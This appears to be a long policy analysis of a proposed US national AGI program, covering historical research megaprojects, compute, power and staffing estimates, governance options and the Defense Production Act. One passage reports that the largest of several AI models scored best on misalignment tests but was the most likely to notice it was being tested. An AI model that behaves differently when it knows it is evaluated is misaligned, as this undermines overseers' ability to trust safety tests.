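Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed computer model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the EU made this goal the center of a ten-year flagship project that was expected to cost more than €1 billion. It cost €607 million, about two-thirds of which came from the EU.

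Soon after the Human Brain Project began, in 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow focus and its management. Its leaders had moved to drop much of the research on thought and behavior. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and turned to building tools that other scientists could use. It delivered detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-like circuits, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

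Limited knowledge of what to compute was a bigger problem than limited computing power. Biologists had a complete wiring diagram for a worm with 302 neurons, while the human brain has about 86 billion. There was no accepted theory of which details a model could safely leave out, so even if the team had built the simulation, it would have had trouble telling whether the simulation was right.

### Lasting economic effects

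Supporters of big programs often argue that they are worthwhile even apart from their goals because they lead to new industries and inventions. Two econometric studies test this claim with unusually good data.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of the American research effort in the Second World War. It signed 2,254 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work on radar, penicillin, rockets and much else, including early research on the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each one a field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970 with an equation that, in simplified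 form, is

ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect.

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes national trends. βₜ measures the remaining relation between wartime funding and patenting in year t. Before 1940, there was no significant difference in growth between clusters with large and small OSRD shares. A gap opened after the war, and doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970 (βₜ of about 0.26 and 0.38). By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters that had received no funding.

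Wartime contractors and later government money explain only part of the gap. New firms also started in these clusters, and others moved in. Funded places may therefore have simply gained what other places lost, and Gross and Sampat acknowledge that they cannot rule this out with their equation. An international comparison partly addresses this concern. In the most heavily funded fields, US patenting grew over 50% more after the war than patenting in Britain and France, relative to fields that OSRD had not funded. OSRD might also have picked places and fields that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that it chose projects to meet urgent military needs, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

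Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, reached a less encouraging result for the space race. NASA tended to hire firms that were already good at space technology, so a simple comparison would credit NASA with growth that might have happened without it. To avoid this, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space program needs, then searched for them in American patents from before 1958. This showed which industries in which counties had the right skills before the space race began. They compared those local industries with others over the period from 1947 to 1992.

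Employment and output in the favored industries grew by 35% to 50%, Kantor says in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study. But the growth did not spread to other local industries or neighboring counties, and the firms got bigger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents of output. An earlier draft, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), put this at about $1.60. Such a large revision is a reason for caution about the exact figure, though neither version found clear technological spillovers. The study covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own centers, so it may miss some of the benefits.

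The two findings are compatible, because one study counts patents and the other measures factory output. The programs also differed, in that OSRD advanced many young technologies at once, while Kantor describes Apollo as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model for AGI partly because of its technological spin-offs. The Apollo finding weakens that argument. They may still be right that AGI would need wide use to be valuable, but Apollo is weak evidence that a big program would lead to wide use.

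Neither study shows whether a government program will reach its goal. Both compare places that received more money with places that received less, within efforts that succeeded. Their methods would have produced the same kind of estimate if no astronaut had reached the Moon. Whalley advises judging such a program by how much one values completing the mission, so a government could not count on spin-offs to justify the cost of an AGI program that failed.

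### Whether money works when the science is ready

The table is weaker evidence than it seems for the lesson usually drawn from this history, that money works when the science is ready. The four successes started from mature science and the three disappointments did not. If one labeled four of the seven programs "ready" at random, the chance of picking exactly the four successes would be 1 in 35. But people who already knew the outcomes chose the cases and judged how ready the science had been, and it is easy to call a field immature after a program has failed in it.

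The difference is harder to see without hindsight. When President Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942, nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction, and nobody would until that December. The Army built factories for two different bomb materials because it did not know which would work. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb and start a much harder one. DARPA's 1983 plan, by contrast, looked well organized, with a list of sub-problems, parallel teams and dated milestones, which are much of what Levin and Maas look for in a runway.

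DARPA had no way to calculate whether solving those sub-problems would be enough. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. An early estimate of about a kilogram was far too low, but better measurements could correct it, and planners could then decide how big the factories should be. Apollo's engineers could work out how large a rocket they needed to lift a given weight, and the genome project's planners could multiply 3 billion letters by a price per letter. But no one could say how many rules or how much computing a vehicle would need to drive safely. Nor can anyone calculate whether solving the sub-problems on today's partial list would be enough for AGI.

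Technical readiness does not guarantee a program's success, either. Stine's comparison includes federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Many of the technologies worked, but the goals of cheap, secure and clean energy often conflicted, and companies and households had to want the results. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* make the same point, that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each served a single customer, the government. An AGI program would resemble the Manhattan Project if the government wanted one system for its own use, and energy research if it wanted AI to benefit the whole economy.

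Famous successes also draw attention away from failures. In 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and cancer remains a leading cause of death. The United States spent about $1 billion over 15 years on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Levin and Maas name five large projects as the closest precedents for AGI, all of them successful, and mention Strategic Computing only in a footnote. They argue there that a sprint to AGI would be worth taking seriously even if nine attempts out of ten were premature. That is reasonable for someone preparing for the consequences of AGI, but a government paying for the attempts would see it differently. At their estimate of $80 billion a year for three and a half years, nine premature attempts would cost about $2.5 trillion.

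The history is least useful on competition with private companies, because no program in the table faced an industry already spending more on the same goal. The genome project came closest. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the genome faster, with a few hundred million dollars and access to the public data. The public project sped up, and the two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000. The public money mattered most for keeping the sequence free for anyone to use. But Celera spent less than the public project, while AI companies spend far more than governments do on AI. Four of them would spend about 18 times the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted cost on infrastructure in 2026 alone, by the figures in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026). The nearest thing to a warning is the Fifth Generation program, because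 ordinary commercial computers overtook its hardware before it ended.

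## Working out the money, chips, power and people needed

Nobody can calculate how much computing AGI would take, so planners have to start from a budget and work out how much computing it would buy and how long it would take to get the chips, power and staff. Epoch AI made the most detailed public attempt in July 2025, and its assumptions are simple enough to check one at a time.

### Epoch AI's 2025 calculation

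Epoch AI started with $244 billion a year for three years, which matches NASA's peak share of US GDP (0.8%). It assumed that 80% of the money would go to hardware, which left $195 billion a year for chips and servers. In 2025 a dollar of such spending bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, or one H100 for about $45,000. Epoch AI expected this to improve by 30% a year, so the three years of purchases would add up to 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's:

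0.8 × $244 billion × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second,

which is about 17 million H100-equivalents. All of them would then work on a single training run for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% of their top speed. The last step doubles the result, because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers that the first step assumed:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

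As a check, Epoch AI also estimated how many chips the country would have if Nvidia's sales stayed on trend. It estimated 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a 100-day run on all of them. Using the 40% and the doubling from above gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead. Epoch AI's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 500 times the largest run known in July 2025 and roughly two years ahead of what it expected without a national project.

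The electricity estimate is the weakest part of the calculation and looks much too low. Epoch AI estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. It concluded that power would not be the main obstacle, since developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. But OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Starting from that figure, 27 million would need about 20 gigawatts, even if new chips became 40% more efficient every year.

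The 2025 estimate seems to treat a chip running at 40% of its top speed as drawing 40% of its top power. But a chip waiting for data still draws most of its top power. Without that assumption, the estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts (7.4 ÷ 0.4), and the planned gas plants would cover less than half of it.

Epoch AI itself listed several other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, might prompt a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. A huge new buyer could drive up chip prices. And developers normally work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, which take time no matter how many chips the developers have.

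### The same budget at the end of 2026

In February 2026, estimates put that year's combined investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own forecasts at the end of October and got $720 billion to $740 billion. He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

These totals depend on what one counts. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that FactSet, a financial data company, reached nearly $800 billion for 2026 by including finance leases and customers' prepayments. But not everything the four companies build is for AI. More than a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business.

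US GDP is now about $32 trillion, so 0.8% of it would be about $260 billion a year. Apollo alone received 0.4%, which would now be about $130 billion. The four companies are investing nearly three times the larger sum and more than five times the smaller one. When Epoch AI made its estimate of $244 billion a year, American companies were already on course to spend roughly that much on Nvidia's AI hardware.

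Here is the calculation again for a program that starts in 2027:

| Step | July 2025 estimate | Late-2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year, at 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion | $260 billion |
| Share for hardware | 80% | 65%, as in Google's third-quarter spending |
| Operations per second per dollar, first year | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰, after two more years of 30% gains |
| H100-equivalents after three years | 17 million | 25 million |
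| 100-day run at 40% of top speed, doubled for 8-bit numbers | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |

The new result is probably too high. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year in the past, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand grew quickly. If a dollar bought no more computing in 2027 than in 2025, the program would get about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

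### What pooling would add

The United States may already have more AI chips than this program would buy in three years. Epoch AI's reference estimate is that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 42 million by the end of 2026. If three-quarters of those chips are in the United States, as the European Commission's figures suggest, the country has about 31 million. That is more than the 27 million Epoch AI had projected for the end of 2027, although the newer count includes chips designed by Google and Amazon.

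| Computers | H100-equivalents | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| One very large site, the size xAI plans for its Colossus 2 | 1.4 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Everything OpenAI uses, if it quadrupled in 2026 as Epoch AI expected | 6.8 million | 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Three years of a program at 0.4% of GDP | 13 million | 0.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Three years of a program at 0.8% of GDP | 25 million | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
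| All AI chips in the United States at the end of 2026 | 31 million | 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

A government that could pool the country's existing computers would therefore have enough for Epoch AI's headline training run without buying any chips. The project would have about 4.6 times as much computing power as OpenAI, which would take OpenAI a little over a year to reach at its recent pace of growth. Epoch AI similarly estimated in 2025 that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

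The gain from pooling chips shrinks as the leading companies acquire a larger share of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million of perhaps 12 million H100-equivalents in the country, so pooling them all would have given a project about seven times OpenAI's total.

Pooling all of the world's AI computing is also unrealistic. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. The rest ran other services, including recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and scientific software, and a project that took all the world's AI computing for 100 days would shut most of those services down. Pooling only the five developers' computers would have produced roughly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three to four times what OpenAI had, and would still have interrupted chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. The chips are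 also spread across many places. A run on 31 million of them would have to connect more than 20 sites the size of the planned Colossus 2, and nobody has shown that this works at close to that scale.

Comparing a public program with private construction makes the program look weaker than it would be, because no single AI developer gets most of that private money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even the smaller version of the program, at $130 billion a year, would exceed the two combined.

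That lead might not last. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $130 billion after about ten months and $260 billion after about 16 months. A program that began in 2027 would still be installing its first chips then. But such growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment each year to keep those developers' computing growing fourfold a year.

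The best time for public money might be when investors lose confidence, because a government could keep building. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after they pay for operations and construction, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. However, $260 billion of public money would add only about a quarter to a $1 trillion industry, or about four months of growth if the industry doubles every year. Private money also hasn't run out yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* studied Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

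### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities used to own most of the leading AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, the private share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while total capacity grew 1.8-fold a year in the public sector and 2.7-fold in the private sector. At those rates, the public share would have been about 11% at the end of 2026.

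*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis. El Capitan has the equivalent of about 44,000 H100 chips, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy it for almost 11 months. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which owns El Capitan, uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

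Governments have recently started to build more. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But a university cluster counts the same as a national data center, so the public share could keep falling even as the number of projects rises.

A low public share means a program would start with little computing power of its own and few staff who have run a cluster of 100,000 chips. It would depend on companies for both, at least for the first few years.

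### Chips and memory

Extra money can increase the supply of AI chips only slowly. A new factory for advanced chips takes around three years to build and equip, and very few companies know how to run one. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage of either processors or memory delays the finished product.

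AI capacity was already short before any government added to demand. In March 2026, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity at Google, Amazon and Microsoft still exceeded supply. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity to it late. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

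Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI computing and suppliers can't increase production that year. If a government then spends another $260 billion and companies keep their budgets the same, prices rise by 26%. The government gets about 21% of the chips, which companies would otherwise have bought, so the world has no more computing than before.

Over several years the result would be better, since higher prices pay for new factories. A government could speed this up by promising to buy chips years in advance, which would help manufacturers that hesitate to expand because they fear a bust. This would be slower than the Manhattan Project for AI that people usually imagine, but it would add to the world's computing power instead of redistributing it.

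### Electricity

Power plants cost far less than the chips they supply. Epoch AI estimated that the 7.4 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in its calculation would cost about $8 billion, a little over 1% of the three-year budget. Even 20 gigawatts would cost around $22 billion.

The main constraint on power is the time it takes to supply it. Epoch AI found that power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, whereas xAI opened its first Colossus data center after just over four months. A developer that wants grid power must also wait for the utility to study the connection and often to build new lines. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) described power as a major constraint that could delay new capacity.

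Companies have moved faster than this history suggests. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a record of 1 gigawatt would rise to 7.4 gigawatts in about 29 months and to 20 gigawatts in about 43. Both would come too late for a program meant to concentrate all its chips in one place within two years. Spreading the chips over several sites makes it easier to find enough power but harder to carry out the training run.

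Emergency powers could shorten the wait. Epoch AI considers redirecting electricity from existing plants near Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, which would leave other users with less until new plants replaced it.

### People

Few people have experience training a frontier model, and almost all of them work for a handful of companies. Paying them would be a minor expense, since 1% of $260 billion would cover 2,600 researchers at $1 million each. Recruiting them would be harder, because most would have to leave companies that are doing the same work and would bid to keep them. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages and recruited some of them personally.

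The best-known evidence on how government research funding affects scientists' pay comes from the economist Austan Goolsbee. His *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Most research money pays salaries, and training a new physicist takes years, so part of a sudden increase in funding goes to higher pay for existing physicists. Goolsbee found the strongest effect in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money buys could be 30% to 50% too high, which would mean that a quarter to a third of the extra money goes to higher pay. Companies also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research of their own.

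Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. The cost of biomedical research, which is mostly salaries, rose 3% to 4% a year, faster than general inflation. Universities also built laboratories and hired scientists, who then applied for grants of their own. When the budget stopped growing, the share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30% to about 20% within three years, and many young researchers the boom had attracted could not get funding.

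Higher prices did not absorb most of the money in either case. Medical research probably lost more from the sudden stop, a risk for any crash program whose budget Congress has to renew. The effect on pay could be worse in AI than the one Goolsbee found, because the government would be looking for a few thousand people instead of a whole profession. But salaries are a much smaller part of the cost of AI research, so the effect he described now matters more for chips. AI agents may also ease the shortage of people, but they would help least with planning, the skill a new program would lack most.

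### Steps that must follow one another

Even with unlimited chips, a developer would be reckless to go straight from a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, to one 400 times as large. Small errors in the data or software that are harmless at one scale can ruin a larger run. Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than OpenAI had expected partly because of the need for scaling experiments and test runs.

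If each run is at most ten times the size of the one before, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take three runs. With 100 days per run and six months between runs to study the results and prepare the next one, the sequence would take about 22 months. Doubling the number of chips could shorten the runs, but not the six-month gaps between them.

Work on security and safety adds further delays. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post about measuring capabilities. A public program with higher standards than a company's would probably pause for longer.

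### Whether computing power is the right measure

The analysis so far treats a larger training run as the program's goal. But better algorithms have recently mattered more than size, as Kaplan noted, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. The run in Epoch AI's headline would be 2,000 times that size.

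backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But "most" allows exceptions. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more, perhaps around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a guess, and a run of that size would still be more than 500 times smaller than the one the updated program could afford.

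OpenAI's models are a second reason to doubt that size alone determines capability. GPT-4.5, a very large model, scores 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, while o3, which had more reinforcement learning on a weaker base model, scores 149.

Developers need computing to find better algorithms. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

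Anthropic's own numbers point the same way. With H100s at 40% of their top speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At $3 an hour, the highest price Denain and Wu assumed, one run costs about $210 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Much of the other 98% goes to serving customers, but the amount left for experiments is surely many times the cost of one run.

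Some better algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. One example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. To use Davidson's invented numbers, it might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer that stopped building large models would lose part of the benefit of its own discoveries.

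Larger models may also be safer. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested.

It is therefore still reasonable to budget for computing, but the size of one run is a poor measure of what the budget buys. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that a single run uses the whole cluster for 100 days. If a program divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, final runs would get the equivalent of about 35 days a year, and the updated figure of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP would fall to about 6 × 10²⁸. The other 330 days would go to experiments, which probably matter more.

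The $210 million is about 5% of what federal agencies reported for AI research in fiscal 2025, so the government could already afford to train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026, but it doesn't know how. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 7 points higher on the company's capability index than Fable 5.2, the best model it sells. A program without access to the methods behind these models would have to spend much of its first few years, and much of its $130 billion or $260 billion a year, rediscovering them.

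## Choosing who would build it and how rivals would respond

A national program would need the leading companies' methods and the people who know them. The possible builders differ mainly in how they would get both. The table shows five options in their usual form, though Congress could change the details of any.

| Option | Who would own the model | Who could stop the work | What the state would add |
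|---|---|---|---|
| New government laboratory | The government | The president, the agency in charge, or Congress by ending the funding | Secure sites, counterintelligence, freedom from customers and investors |
| Merger of companies' staff and computers | A joint venture under government control | The officials who run it | Pooled chips and shared methods |
| Contracts with several companies | Each company, with a license for the government | Each company, or the government for the part it pays for | A guaranteed buyer, security standards, outside testing |
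| Apollo-style effort across industry and universities | Many owners | No one person, though Congress could end the funding | Money for neglected research, data and wider use |
| International consortium | The member countries | The members by vote, perhaps with an American veto | Allies' money and chip suppliers |

### A government laboratory or a merger

A government laboratory would give the state the clearest control. The most detailed plan for a government-backed project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), for which the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists. They think the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project, because it already knows how to run supercomputers and guard nuclear secrets. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some in government, didn't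 think the government would run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have companies build the AI and limit officials to general supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a merger in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies would "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) join a national effort, perhaps as a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would at first be the most powerful weapon, and that no democracy lets a company's chief executive command a nuclear arsenal. He also doubts that any company could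 protect such a model from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help.

The prediction had not come true by May 2026. Dubach noted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines, however, run to 2028 or later.

A merger would bring the largest immediate gain in chips and shared knowledge, but only if the researchers stayed. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous writer who worked on the technical side of a leading AI company, expects that many would leave. Much of the knowledge at such a company is in its employees' heads, many of the best researchers are rich enough to quit, and California lets them move to a competitor at any time. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's safeguards. Work slows,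 a few senior researchers leave, and investors start to worry. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind and guaranteeing its debts.

The best real-world evidence for this view is Meta, which still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026, despite spending heavily on hiring. However, the scenario assumes that unhappy researchers can join a strong competitor. If all the leading American companies merged, they could only join weaker ones or go abroad. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be doing most of the research by then, which would make departures less damaging, but agents still depend on people for planning.

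### Contracts, an Apollo-style effort or a consortium

Contracts with several companies are closest to what the USCC proposed. The companies keep their staff and continue to compete, and the government can drop the weakest, as South Korea does. But the companies also keep their secrets, so the government may pay for the same discovery several times. Harris and Harris suggest splitting the cost. Investors would fund better capabilities and receive the profits from any model the project could safely sell, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight, which are less profitable. The case for this is stronger now, because the largest companies' yearly investment has more than doubled from the $300 billion they cited.

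Chessen and Martell want an Apollo-style program to spread AI through the whole economy. It would fund AI designs that companies neglect, safety research, new nuclear plants, and data on how experts solve real problems. Local offices would help small businesses use AI, much as agricultural extension offices advise farmers. Chessen and Martell worry that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. They argue that the adoption of nuclear power slowed because people associated it with bombs, even though it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. High construction costs also slowed its adoption, so the comparison is only partly convincing.

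The Apollo-style plan's breadth is also its main weakness as a way to build AGI. Most of the money would help people use AI, and the research teams might never combine their results into one system. If one team built something dangerous, no single official could stop all the teams.

An international consortium could draw on more countries' money and suppliers. Aschenbrenner would include Britain, where much of Google DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would offer other countries, even non-democratic ones, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

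*An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty. In a podcast on the same series of papers, Forethought discusses the "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat began in 1964 as a jointly owned network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American member started with about 61%. Similar voting rules could make an AGI consortium acceptable to the US government, but would also make it less international. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might similarly see a US-led consortium as an American project.

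### What the Defense Production Act can compel

If companies refused to take part, the government would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law behind the priority ratings in the USCC's proposal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) mentions the Act as a possible route to centralization. The Act gives the president much more power over chips and computers than over people.

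| What the government might demand | Legal position under the Act |
|---|---|
| First place in the queue for chips or cloud computing | Well established |
| Use of a company's data centers for the project | Covered by the wording, but largely untested |
| Ownership of a data center or model | No such power since 1953 |
| A new or retrained model | Disputed |
| Researchers' labor | Employment contracts excluded from the priority power |

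The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. A second power lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government could use it to reserve Amazon's or Microsoft's AI data centers for a training run, but it has barely used this power since the Korean War. The government could also order a company to provide research as a service, but the company's researchers would still be free to resign.

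The original Act let the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War, and that precedent would also be an obstacle for a president who seized an AI company without a new law. Congress could pass a law to nationalize AI companies, but the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property the government takes. Investors value the largest AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars each, so buying even one could cost more than a year of the $260 billion program.

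The government came closest to testing these powers on an AI company in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's models without the company's limits on military use (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the legality depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same model on different terms, both sides would have a reasonable case, though the broad wording on allocation would slightly favor the government. An order to retrain the model would look much more like a demand for a new product. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

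A few days later the administration apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The administration instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. The threat therefore left the legal question open. But Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a court ruling, because companies may give in to avoid the risk.

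The distinction between old and new products seriously limits an AGI program. An AGI model would by definition be new, so the government would have its weakest legal case for demanding the product it most wanted. It could get chips ahead of a company far more easily than it could make the company explain how to use them.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes other practical limits of the Act. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise get what it needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might well qualify. The Act also lets the government subsidize new factories, but Congress must approve spending of more than $50 million to fix any one shortage, and a single advanced chip factory costs billions.

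A bill that would narrow these powers by restricting the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters passed its House committee 41–0 in April 2026. It might not stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself. Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Trump used it on October 22 to support oil production, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), so he evidently considered it still in force. The Act had lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, which is a reason not to base a multiyear program on it.

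### The dispute over nationalization

In 2026 some politicians wanted the government to own part of the AI companies, whether or not it ran an AGI program. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the large ones, and the press reported early talks between senior officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government already held stakes in 40 companies by November and describes these stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy.

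The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on October 30, he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men. He criticizes a bill that Anthropic supports because, by his account, regulators could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. After some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

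His best argument is about democratic control. One Anthropic researcher he cites puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If that is roughly right, the public has a strong claim to help decide whether the work continues. But the Act does not allow the confiscation he wants, and public ownership would not make the technology safe by itself.

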